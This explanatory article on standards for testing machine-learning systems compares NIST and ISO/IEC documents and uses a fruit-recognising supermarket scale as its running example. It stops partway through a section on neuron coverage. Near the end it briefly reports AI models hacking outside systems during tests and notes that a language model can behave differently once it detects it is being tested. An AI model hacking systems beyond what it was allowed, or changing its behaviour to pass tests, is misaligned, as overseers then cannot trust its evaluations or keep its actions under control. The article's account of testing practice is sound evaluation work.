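# Standards for Testing Machine-Learning Systems: Robustness, Interpretability, Traceability and Testability

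## What is a testing standard, and why does machine learning need its own?

A testing standard is a published document, agreed among many organisations, that sets out how to check whether a product or system does what it should. Engineers have long used such standards for road vehicles, medical devices and ordinary software. Standards bodies, governments and companies are now writing them for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. This checking is usually called testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The case for separate standards is that established testing methods rely on assumptions about a program that no longer hold when it learns its behaviour from examples.

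### Standards, laws, guidelines and benchmarks

The word "standard" covers more than test procedures. The US government's definition, in the budget-office document OMB Circular A-119, includes rules and characteristics for "common and repeated use" that apply to products, the processes and production methods behind them, and management practices. Four organisations concerned with the long-term effects of AI (FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI) adopted that definition when they advised the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on its plans for AI.

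A process standard sets out how an organisation should work. ISO/IEC 42001, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, does this for the management of AI. A product standard sets the properties a product must have, as IEC 60730 does for automatic electronic controls. A test-method standard describes how to take a measurement, so that laboratories can compare their results. For example, a draft from ISO/IEC (2025) gives methods for measuring the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A buyer will usually want a standard of each kind, because a firm can follow an excellent process and still ship a poor model, and a test method doesn't define what result is good enough.

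In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of US experts described regulations as legally binding and concerned with essential requirements, and standards as voluntary, based on consensus and concerned with specific requirements and test methods. Standards bodies can usually revise their documents faster than legislators can, though the committee thought neither process was quick. Regulators in many countries base their rules on international standards such as ISO 26262, on the functional safety of road vehicles, or ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices.

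A guideline is looser still, because it offers advice that nobody can formally conform to or violate. The testing framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, written for government teams, carries a notice that it is neither a checklist nor a rigid standard, and departments may tailor it as they like. A benchmark, by the common definition used in CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, is one or more datasets, together with a metric (a defined quantity computed from the results), that a community of researchers adopts to compare methods. It ranks models on its own data and has no pass mark for any particular job. Where accuracy on a known dataset is all that counts, a model that has memorised the data can outrank one that copes better with real-world variety.

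Standards also differ in breadth. In its plan for federal work on AI standards, NIST (2019) distinguished horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, from vertical ones, which apply to a single sector. Breadth limits how detailed a standard can be. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a horizontal standard meant to apply to any sector or type of system. NIST concluded that such a document could offer only a framework and a toolkit, because the field was moving too fast for anything more technical.

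Sector standards can be more exact than general ones because their writers know the hazards and the regulator. Regulators differ even in when they get involved. The US aviation regulator normally joins early in the development of a safety system, while the road-safety regulator more often joins near the end. The National Academies committee concluded that machine learning needs both general and sector standards, and that someone has to coordinate them.

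### Four words that people run together

Suppose a supermarket chain orders a self-checkout scale that recognises fruit and vegetables through a camera. The specification requires the scale to identify at least 95% of single, unbagged items correctly. The supplier tries the scale on 2,000 such items, following a fixed, repeatable procedure, and it correctly identifies 1,930 of them, or 96.5%. Running and scoring these trials is testing. Comparing the result with the required 95% is verification, and the scale passes. The chain then installs it in a shop where most customers leave their fruit in thin plastic bags. Its accuracy drops to 80%, and the staff spend the day making corrections. Checking whether the scale serves the shop's purpose is validation, and the scale fails. Evaluation includes all of these activities, as well as interviewing the cashiers about their complaints, which is not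 testing.

The example follows the table of definitions in the NIST outline. Evaluation, the broadest term, means using a clear and documented method to determine how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and NIST takes their definitions from ISO 9000, a standard on quality management. Verification checks whether the output of development meets the requirements that development started from, and validation checks whether the product meets the requirements of its intended use. Testing is one of several methods, and it follows a strictly specified procedure to determine measurable characteristics. The 95% in the example is an acceptance criterion, which is the value a metric must reach under stated conditions for a system to pass.

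On this account, validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, which a supplier may not have. The developer of a model knows how it was built but often has little idea what resellers and their customers will do with it. The customers know what they need but cannot see inside the model, so neither the developer nor the customers can complete all of TEVV alone.

The US Air Force has long divided its testing in a similar way, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specifications and contract. Operational testing then checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it in realistic conditions. The committee found no clear boundary between the two phases for AI, because developers keep retraining a model after it enters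 service.

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that machine-learning researchers often use "testing" and "validation" to mean a stage of development at which they score a trained model on data withheld from training. A developer who reports that a model "passed validation" may therefore mean only that it did well on those withheld examples, which for the scale could be 2,000 more photographs of unbagged fruit.

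### What ordinary software testing takes for granted

The supermarket scale contains two kinds of software. One part multiplies weight by price, so 0.450 kg of pears at €2.40 a kilogram comes to €1.08. The other part, the learned model, identifies the items on the scale as pears. Testing the multiplication is routine, and it shows what testers normally rely on.

The price calculation has a written rule that covers every possible input, and a tester can derive the corner cases from it: an empty scale, a weight above the maximum, a missing price. Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a pear looks like, so examples take its place. The requirement is then only a success rate over some population of photographs, and someone has to specify that population. At a workshop recorded in NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report*, Michael Hind of IBM Research said the difference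 lies in these corner cases. Testers of conventional and machine-learning software both compare actual output with expected output, but in machine learning the corner cases are often ill-defined or unknown.

Testers of ordinary software can also read the code. In 2025 the National Academies listed code analysis among the basic tools of safety engineering, along with system specification, hazard analysis and the study of how parts fail. A deep-learning model has code too, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters set by an optimisation procedure. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) states that the optimisation by itself guarantees nothing about whether the resulting function meets expectations in a specific application. NIST's outline calls formal verification, or mathematical proof of correctness, "not generally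 achievable" for large models, and a safety specialist from the chip maker NVIDIA told the 2023 committee that no known formal method can demonstrate the correctness of AI. Some of the scrutiny therefore has to move from the code to the training data. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats that data as no less important than code, and asks developers to keep track of its versions so that they can repeat tests after a change.

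Large programs are testable largely because engineers can take them apart. They check each unit alone, then check that the units work together. A neural network does not divide into units with separate jobs, and even whole networks are hard to treat as separate parts, as a problem that NVIDIA described to the committee shows. Engineers often make a system more reliable by adding a second component that has to fail as well before any harm results. If each of two components fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one in a million:

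10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Two networks trained on similar pictures may not be independent, because the same odd lighting can make both fail. If a tenth of each network's failures come from such a shared cause, the joint rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their separate failure rates. The National Academies committee knew of no technology for analysing these common-cause failures in deep networks, which leaves the combined failure rate hard to quantify. One design that NVIDIA presented pairs a network with conventional rule-based software and lets a third module choose between them. Multiplying the failure rates is defensible there only if the engineers can show that the two fail for different reasons.

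Finally, testers of ordinary software know the right answer and expect it every time. One wrong price is a defect, and a programmer will find the faulty line. The scale's camera made 70 mistakes on 2,000 items and passed. That result is an estimate, and its reliability depends on how the testers chose the items. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* requires test samples drawn independently and truly at random from the domain of application, which would have included plastic bags from the start. But a dangerous situation that arises once in 100,000 cases has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,000, so testers also have to look for rare hazards deliberately.

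The estimate can also become outdated. The recogniser may go wrong as soon as the shop stocks a new variety of apple, whereas a correct multiplication will still be correct in ten years. The 2023 committee said that deployed models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data.

None of these difficulties is unique to machine learning. Large conventional programs are complicated too, and according to NIST's outline, other systems share much of the complexity. The old methods also remain useful, since the scale's price calculation still needs its ordinary tests. But the evidence indicates that a learned component weakens, all at once, everything testers usually rely on. A standard for such components therefore has to add rules on sampling, data and repeating tests over time.

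### The properties that testers ask for

Much of the work on these standards concerns a few properties. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built on. The scale, for example, was not robust to plastic bags. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the requirement, data, model version and decisions behind it. Testability is how far a system and its requirements can be tested with clear results at a feasible cost. Feasibility matters in practice, and the US Department of Defense (2025), in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, asks testers to secure a viable test programme as well as testability in principle.

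Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a particular output that a given audience can use. A system can be explainable without being interpretable. A scale that displays "matched on colour and shape" gives the customer a usable reason, but the engineers may still not know how the network reached its answer, and the displayed reason may not be the true one. Draft principles that NIST published in 2020 called for evidence and reasons that vary with the audience, from users of a product to people checking compliance with the law, according to a summary for lawyers in *NIST Seeking Comments on Draft AI Principles* (Thomas, 2020).

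All of these involve uncertainty, which includes both how much confidence a model should assign to a single output and how sure testers can be of a measured rate such as 96.5%.

### The 2020 report

Military buyers noticed early that they lacked suitable tests. In October 2020 Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz published *Building Trust Through Testing*, which urged the US Defense Department to adapt its TEVV to machine learning, including deep learning. Flournoy had been the department's under secretary for policy and Haines a deputy director of the CIA. Chefitz worked at WestExec Advisors, the consultancy that Flournoy ran and that released the report. The report opens with great-power competition and a technological revolution, in lines reproduced in WestExec Advisors' *Michèle Flournoy co-authors report with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz*, and its argument is accordingly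 about speed. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the three argued that robust testing would increase trust in machine learning and so speed up its deployment.

The obstacles they named included brittleness, the availability of data and the integration of complex systems. A brittle system, roughly the opposite of a robust one, works well in familiar conditions and fails abruptly outside them. CSET reports that they asked the department to invest in priority research with industry and academia, to set up a coordinating body for TEVV within the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and to develop a risk-based framework tailored to the testing and safety of machine learning. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, a reprint from the news site FedScoop, reports that they also asked Congress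 for new budget authority so that the department could buy testing tools and studies from private firms. Flournoy ruled out any "one-size-fits-all" method for such testing at the launch.

Speakers there disagreed more about how much time testing would take than about whether it was needed. Jane Pinelis, who led testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described a fear inside the department that testing could become a "bottleneck". Flournoy shared the worry about losing ground to adversaries, but she pointed out that they would try to poison data and make systems malfunction. She wanted money for red-teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker.

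Progress was slow. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Pentagon's office for operational testing had still not published formal, department-wide guidance on testing AI. The department's guidebook for developmental testing followed in February 2025. A month later CNAS (2025), a think tank that Flournoy had co-founded, released a report by Josh Wallin that again called for testing to keep pace with the technology. In January 2026, according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that requires it to take up the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive any testing requirement not set by statute.

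## What should a standard for testing machine learning cover?

By late 2026, organisations that wanted general guidance on testing machine learning had three documents to use. NIST released an outline of its planned standard in July 2025, and ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 42119-2, that November. In August 2026, NIST issued a draft method for designing assessments, called TEVV-Athlon. The three documents have different gaps, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what a complete standard would contain.

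### Risks, concepts and objectives

TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (final draft, 2025), takes a risk-based approach. Testers list the ways a system could fail, rate each by how likely and how harmful it is, and focus most of their effort on the highest-risk failures. The ISO/IEC committees for software engineering (SC 7) and AI (SC 42) developed the draft together, building on the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of standards for testing any kind of software.

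Suppose the shop with the fruit-recognising scale weighs 1,000 items a day, 300 of them unbagged. At the 3.5% error rate from the supplier's trial, the unbagged items should produce about 10 mistakes. But the shop's accuracy is only 80%, which means 200 mistakes a day, so about 190 must involve bags and the testers should start there. They should also consider the harm each mistake does, since confusing two kinds of apple may cost a customer ten cents, while confusing a potato with a mango may cost rather more. The specification has about one page on identifying risks and about four on an example risk assessment, so readers will probably learn this part from the example.

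NIST's outline starts with concepts so that suppliers, testers and buyers share a vocabulary before they choose methods. A NIST report from January 2026 also calls common concepts and terminology essential if different evaluation methods are to work together. The outline then covers the limits of testing. Testers cannot turn every requirement into criteria they can check, and NIST doubts that testing will ever fully settle heavily debated questions such as ethical behaviour. People who receive a test report also need to know that many findings will be probabilities.

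The outline's other main clause is about the organisation that does the testing. It covers who sets the objectives, which interested parties have a say, how much money is available, whether the assessors are independent, and who acts on the findings. In NIST's example of how this can go wrong, a company wants to know whether its AI system is secure but defines security as a property of the model alone. Even excellent tests will then miss a weakness in the infrastructure around the model.

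The third document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment, starting from what an organisation wants to find out. In that assessment, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks". A university notice, UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains", or roughly the things the organisation has decided to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate.

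The draft includes an example assessment. For the supermarket scale, the chain might first state its objective as shorter queues without wrong bills. It would then choose recognition accuracy, time per customer and staff workload as its three Blocks. One Event could be a laboratory run on 2,000 items and another a Saturday in a real shop, with the till's log and a questionnaire for cashiers as Tools. In the third stage, the chain would run the Events and might measure an accuracy of 96.5% in the laboratory and 80% in the shop.

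In the last stage the chain works out what those figures mean for its decision. If each correction takes 15 seconds, the cost in staff time per day is:

Shop rate: 1,000 × 0.20 × 15 s = 3,000 s = 50 minutes

Laboratory rate: 1,000 × 0.035 × 15 s = 525 s ≈ 9 minutes

The chain might still buy the scale if the queues shrink enough, or it might send the supplier away to photograph plastic bags.

NIST has already run one multi-part evaluation, separately from AI 200-2. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which NIST put seven AI applications, submitted by five organisations, through model testing, red-teaming and field testing. Such assessments are therefore feasible, at least for a handful of volunteers.

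A drawback of custom assessments is that their results are hard to compare. If one supplier reports its scale's accuracy in a laboratory and a rival reports the minutes its scale saves in a shop, the buyer cannot tell which scale is better. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, but a buyer comparing two bids may well want the same test applied to both.

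### Levels, data and techniques

Of the three, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 covers testing practice most fully. Its main clause has sections on test levels, test types, design techniques and coverage measures.

A test level is how much of the system testers examine at once, such as a single component, several components together or the whole product. Testing at different levels helps locate faults. If the scale fails in the shop, the cause may be the model, the camera, or the software that passes pictures between them, and a test of the whole product will not show which. Testers also should not judge the whole product by testing the model alone. NIST warns that components that work well in one evaluation may behave differently once people interact with them. A standard should therefore ask for tests at more than one level.

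The specification includes specialist tests for data quality and AI models as well as the common types of software test. Data tests come first because labelling errors can be mistaken for faults in the model. Suppose staff mislabelled peaches as nectarines in 60 of the 2,000 test photographs. A perfect recogniser would then score only 97%, and the supplier could spend weeks looking for 60 faults that are not in the model. Mislabelled training photographs are worse, because the model learns from them.

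Some useful checks don't require running any software. The specification explains how to apply ISO/IEC 20246, a standard on reviewing documents through inspections, walkthroughs and technical reviews. The scale's requirement covered "single, unbagged items". A shop manager reviewing it in a meeting would probably have objected, and the meeting would have cost far less than installing the scale.

Design techniques help testers choose cases when they cannot try everything. With 40 products, three kinds of packaging, four kinds of lighting and five degrees of ripeness, the scale faces:

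40 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 2,400 combinations

At 20 photographs each, that makes 48,000. NIST describes this growth as a "combinatorial explosion" and notes that organisations have limited time and money. One established remedy, pairwise testing, requires only that every pair of values appears together at least once. Here 200 combinations are enough, because each of the 40 products must appear at each of the five degrees of ripeness, and testers can vary the packaging and lighting along the way. However, pairwise testing may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as a green banana in a cloudy bag under dim light. Coverage measures then record what proportion of the possible combinations the chosen tests include.

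The final draft of the specification covers specialist data tests in about three pages and specialist model tests in about two. Two pages is enough to list the kinds of test, but not to teach a tester how to carry them out. ISO/IEC leaves further topics to other parts of the 42119 series, including verification and validation analysis (part 3), red-teaming (part 7) and text-generating systems (part 8).

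NIST plans to include a catalogue of testing methods in an appendix. Each entry would describe a method's inputs, outputs, suitable situations and weaknesses, such as contamination, which occurs when test questions have leaked into the training data. A separate appendix would contain worked examples, from requirements to report. If NIST carries this out, readers will get advice on choosing between methods, which they cannot get from a list of test types.

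### A checklist of contents

Together, the three documents suggest nine things that a complete standard should require testers to settle. The first two are the object and level of the test, meaning exactly what they are testing, and the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work. An accuracy figure has no clear meaning unless testers state both. For the scale, it would be enough to write "model version 3.1 on the shop's own camera, with bagged and unbagged items, under the shop's lights, from opening to closing."

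The third is data. Testers should state where the test examples came from, how they chose them, who labelled them and how they kept them apart from the training data.

A standard should then cover the properties to test and the metrics for each. NIST lists typical concerns: security, functional safety, misuse, privacy, quality, and performance and efficiency. A property is usually vaguer than its metric, so the metric leaves something out. To measure user satisfaction, one of NIST's examples, an organisation could either collect narrow measures by computer or survey users. The narrow measures tend to give more consistent results, which NIST calls reliability, but they may miss what users care about, which reduces the test's validity. For example, the supermarket could count screen taps consistently without finding out that the scale's voice irritates customers.

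The sixth item is the acceptance criterion. No general standard can set one value for every system, since 95% may be good enough for fruit but would be far too low for brakes. A standard can instead require the buyer and supplier to agree on the value before seeing any results. It should also guard against Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure may stop being a good one when people make it their target. According to Marks, NIST discusses this law in the TEVV-Athlon draft and warns that results optimised for a benchmark may be a poor guide to real-world performance.

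Sample size, the seventh item, determines how strong the evidence from a pass is. A scale that is right 94% of the time falls short of the required 95%, but on a random sample of 200 items it will still reach 95% about one time in three. On 2,000 items it will do so about one time in 30. Two suppliers could therefore report the same pass based on very different evidence. A standard doesn't have to prescribe 2,000 items for everyone, but it should make testers choose a number beforehand and justify it by the chance that a bad system would pass.

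The eighth item is reporting, for which the NIST outline is the most useful of the three. NIST wants reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure, how accurate, general and uncertain the results are, which environmental factors affected them, and why the evaluators made their choices. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, similarly recommends that before relying on any result, managers ask what was not tested. For the scale, a line stating that no bagged items were tested would have helped the chain avoid the problem.

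Finally, a standard should specify when to test again. NIST regards results as time-bound and suggests continuous or regular re-evaluation where the objectives call for it. A complete standard would name the events that require a retest, such as a new model version, a new camera or a new range of fruit. It would also require results for each product, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on one product falls. Suppose the test set has 50 photographs of each of 40 products, and an update raises the total correct from 1,930 to 1,940, or 97%. The number of avocados correct could still have dropped from 48 to 30, offset by small gains on other fruit.

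The table compares the three documents on these nine items. "No clause" means the specification has no heading for the item, although it may mention the item elsewhere.

| Item | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | NIST outline | NIST AI 200-2 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and level | Clause on test levels | Warns against judging a system by one component | Left to the organisation |
| Operating domain | No clause | Use case and context, as a condition of validation | Follows from the organisation's objectives |
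| Data | Specialist data-quality tests | Sampling, in general terms | Left to the organisation |
| Properties | Follow from the risks | List of typical concerns | Blocks that the organisation chooses |
| Metrics | Coverage measures | How to make an objective measurable | Defined in the second stage |
| Acceptance criteria | No clause | Asks for testable criteria, gives no values | No standard pass mark |
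| Sample size | No clause | Samples must allow generalisation, no numbers | Left to the organisation |
| Reporting | Templates from the 29119 series | Detailed list of contents | Interpretation in the last stage |
| Retesting | Test processes across the life cycle | Regular or continuous, where needed | Left to the organisation |

The three documents are weakest on acceptance criteria and sample size, which together determine whether a system passes. An organisation could follow all three carefully and still approve a poor system after testing it on 50 examples.

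### How much detail belongs in the standard?

NIST chose to leave methods to an appendix because they are diverse and, in some cases, immature, according to its note to reviewers. It had held a similar view for years. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), its planners did not believe that a single meaningful metric or method for all of AI was possible.

There is good evidence that parts of the field are unsettled. In a later list of open questions, NIST asked how evaluators can achieve construct validity. Its example was a developer who claims that a model has mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only accuracy at answering maths problems. Experts should not make a test compulsory before they agree on what it measures. If a method enters an international standard too early, people may also keep using it after it stops being useful, until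 the committee finishes a revision.

The argument from immaturity is weaker for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The outline itself describes supervised learning as "relatively mature", with well-established methods. The supermarket scale is a supervised system, as are many medical-image readers and defect detectors. NIST could put firm requirements on sampling and reporting for these systems into the core text now. The January 2026 NIST report also lists TEVV methods and metrics among the topics that urgently need standards, yet the outlined standard mostly leaves them out.

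An annex to an ISO or IEC document can be normative, meaning that anyone claiming conformity must follow it, or informative, meaning that it is only advice. NIST describes its planned appendix of methods as a "necessarily incomplete" catalogue, so it would presumably be informative. A company could then conform to the standard without using any of the methods in the appendix.

NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. Business groups such as TechNet (2025) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) submitted theirs that day, and other organisations questioned the scope. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, stresses the importance of separate, detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. There is a good reason to separate it, since validation depends on the intended use and a general-purpose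 model has thousands of uses. The argument against is that most organisations use such a model inside a product with a specific purpose, and a hospital that buys such a product needs a single account of testing that covers both the model and its purpose there. The Forum draws on the expertise of its member firms, which also have an interest in the guidance because it will affect them.

Hugging Face (2025), a platform that hosts more than two million public models, argued that evaluation "is not limited to TEVV" and also includes benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. This disagreement is partly about words, since NIST's own definition of evaluation is already broad, but it is also substantive. Checking a system against requirements will not reveal an effect that nobody wrote a requirement for, such as cashiers who stop noticing wrong prices because the scale is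 usually right. But an impact study can take months and rarely ends in a pass or a fail, so a buyer cannot easily write one into a contract. A standard could call for such studies after a system enters service and keep them out of the acceptance test.

Adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming, could also go in either the core text or an annex. The argument for the core text is that attackers don't pick inputs at random. The scale's 96.5% figure doesn't show how it would perform against a customer who has discovered that a strip of brown paper makes it identify saffron as onions. The argument for an annex is that attacks change faster than almost anything else in the field, and some systems have no likely attackers. NIST also found that people use "red teaming" in conflicting ways, both within AI and between AI and other fields. A reasonable division would require every tester to ask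 who might gain by fooling the system, and leave the current attacks to a document that a committee can replace quickly.

Others want more standardisation than NIST proposes. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Jake Taylor set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that evaluates advanced models, and now runs Axiomatic AI. He argues that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and points to disclosures in the summer of 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outside systems during tests. Shared tools would make results comparable, unlike custom assessments. Formal checks suit fewer tasks. They work well on mathematical proofs, where a program can confirm each step without any information about the model that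 wrote it, but no such program can confirm that an object is a pear.

NIST has begun to write detailed guidance in separate documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, AI 800-2, on a single method of evaluating language models, and describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The 42119 series is also divided into parts that committees can revise one at a time. This arrangement reduces much of the worry about pace. Rules on stating the operating domain, fixing the acceptance criterion in advance and justifying the sample size will go out of date slowly, and they could go into the core text before there is agreement on how to test an AI agent.

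How NIST will respond to the comments is still unclear. At the end of July 2026, it listed only an outline for the TEVV standard, although it had just published a full draft of its other pilot standard, on public documentation. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide deck by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, describes staff as working to turn the outlines and feedback into text. No full TEVV draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the comments closed, although NIST set up the project partly to speed up the development of standards. After publishing a draft, NIST plans to revise it in response to further comments and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST expects to have no more say over the final text than any other contributor.

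## What makes a machine-learning system testable?

A standard can require a test only if someone can carry it out, and machine-learning systems differ greatly in how testable they are. Testability depends on six conditions. The requirement must be one the system could fail. Testers must know the right answer and be able to set the inputs and observe enough of the system's behaviour. They should also be able to test the parts separately, and the whole test programme has to be affordable. The supermarket scale meets most of these conditions, while a drone that chooses its own route meets very few.

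### Requirements, inputs and outputs

The chain can test its requirement that the scale recognise at least 95% of single, unbagged items. It couldn't test a requirement to recognise fruit "reliably", because the supplier could call almost any result reliable. No number of correct answers can confirm that the scale never confuses a potato with a mango, though one mistake would refute it. The chain should instead set a maximum rate for that mistake and work out how many trials it needs to check that rate.

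An average rate is rarely enough on its own. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the department's test teams to describe average and worst-case performance separately, because the errors of many learned models follow no predictable statistical distribution. A planned set of trials may be enough to estimate the average, but testers have to search deliberately for failures to find the worst case.

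Inputs can be hard to set exactly. If a cashier lifts a pear off the scale and puts it back, the camera records slightly different pixels, and a brittle model may give a different answer. DoD notes that testers may therefore be unable to reproduce a test exactly. The scale's supplier can solve this by letting testers feed saved pictures straight into the model.

Saved pictures are much less useful for testing a system that controls its own viewpoint. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a study from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of a drone that moves to get a better view of an object it cannot identify. A recording made from the original position doesn't contain the better view, so testers need a simulator or a live flight. The simulator has to reproduce whatever affects the drone's decisions, but if those decisions are opaque, the testers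 don't yet know what that is. Live flights avoid this problem, but they are very expensive and use an aircraft that nobody has shown to be safe.

Testers also need to see more than the final output. The scale displays one word, but the model behind it gives every product a score. If it correctly identifies a pear by only 0.51 to 0.49, a different lamp could easily make the answer wrong. Designers have to make such scores available early on. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wants testers involved early so that requirements allow for testability and systems carry the necessary instruments. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods, which presumably means recording a machine's internal decisions as well as its movements. Instruments help less if a system behaves differently in tests than in use, as a language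 model can when it detects that it is being tested.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the correct output. For the price calculation, the oracle is a multiplication. For the scale's camera, it is a person who looks at the fruit, which is slower but still works. Often, though, nobody can say what the correct output is. Nobody knows today whether a borrower will repay a loan in five years, and two good summaries of a report may have hardly a sentence in common. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reports that most test cases for machine learning lack a reliable oracle.

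Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how outputs relate to each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and then compares the two outputs. Suppose the supermarket has 1,000 photographs from its own scale, each showing one item, and nobody has labelled them. A tester darkens every photograph by 30%. The fruit is still the same fruit, so the model should give the same name as before:

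f(T(x)) = f(x)

Here x is the original photograph, T is the darkening and f is the model. One photograph comes back as "pear" and its darker copy as "potato". The tester can record a failure without knowing what was on the scale, since both answers cannot be right. If the name changes for 60 of the 1,000 photographs, the model has made at least 60 mistakes on the 2,000 pictures:

60 ÷ 2,000 = 3%

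The true error rate may be much higher than the rate of failed metamorphic tests. If the model calls a pear an apple in both pictures, the relation holds and the test misses the mistake. A model that always answered "banana" would pass. Metamorphic tests can reveal errors with little effort, but a pass is weak evidence, and a standard should not let them replace labelled examples where people can supply the labels.

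The method also depends on choosing relations that are true. Darkening a photograph by 30% is harmless, but darkening it by 99% leaves nothing to recognise, and shifting the colours may make a lime look like a lemon. Mirroring a picture of the road may not change a self-driving car's steering from 10° left to 10° right, because the mirrored car is on the wrong side of the road and a good model might steer back. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore stress that testers need strong domain knowledge. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called DeepTest that creates such test pictures by changing brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation.

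Differential testing is another way to test without an oracle. Testers give the same input to several systems built for the same job and investigate any disagreement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a project, CRADLE, that ran 30 models on three competing deep-learning frameworks and found several bugs and more than 100 inconsistencies. Differential testing requires at least two systems and misses any mistake they all make, which is a real risk with networks trained on similar pictures.

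### How much have the tests covered?

Programmers commonly measure statement coverage, the proportion of a program's lines that the tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because processing a single photograph runs almost all of the code. Testers have to measure coverage of something else, most obviously the conditions in which the system will be used.

Suppose the scale's performance may depend on six conditions: lighting, packaging, ripeness, position on the plate, dirt on the camera and the angle of the fruit. With five values for each, the number of combinations is:

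5⁶ = 15,625

Pairwise testing only has to cover each pair of values from two different conditions. Six conditions can be paired in 15 ways, and each pairing has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 375. Each test includes one value for each condition, so it covers 15 pairs. Covering all 375 takes at least 375 ÷ 15 = 25 tests, and 25 are enough if no pair repeats.

One way to do this is to number each condition's values from 0 to 4 and call the first two conditions a and b. The values of a and b can be combined in 25 ways, one for each test. The other four conditions take the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. For example, the test with a = 2 and b = 3 has the values 2, 3, 0, 3, 1, 4.

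The six conditions have 20 × 125 = 2,500 three-way combinations, and the 25 tests include only 25 × 20 = 500 of them, so a fault that needs one particular set of three values has an 80% chance of being missed. A similar recipe covers all 2,500 with 125 tests, which may be worth the extra work. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite studies suggesting that most failures in software involve interactions among six or fewer features. This helps limit the testing of a program with a hundred settings, but with only six conditions here, covering every six-way interaction means running all 15,625 combinations.

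A more serious gap arises only with learned models. A conventional program usually treats every case of "dim light, thin bag" alike, so one test of that combination is evidence about the rest. A network may recognise one pear in a thin bag but fail on the next. DoD cautions that such sets of tests, called covering arrays, may not capture the range of a learned model's behaviour. Aircraft engineers know from physics that performance changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they can test there. For most learned models, no theory predicts where abrupt changes occur, and they may be scattered throughout the operating domain. DoD suggests automated searches that use the result of each test to choose the next.

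Coverage also depends on what the list's writers thought to include. If nobody had thought of packaging, the chain could have achieved 100% pairwise coverage without testing any plastic bags. DoD (2024), a manual on operational testing, gives two examples of measures that partly address this: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the combinations of features found in real operation also appear in the data. The second measure requires a good sample from the real setting.

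### Neuron coverage

An early proposal was to measure coverage inside the network. A neuron in such a network is a small calculation that turns several numbers into one, and researchers call it activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the proportion of neurons that at least one test activates:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons

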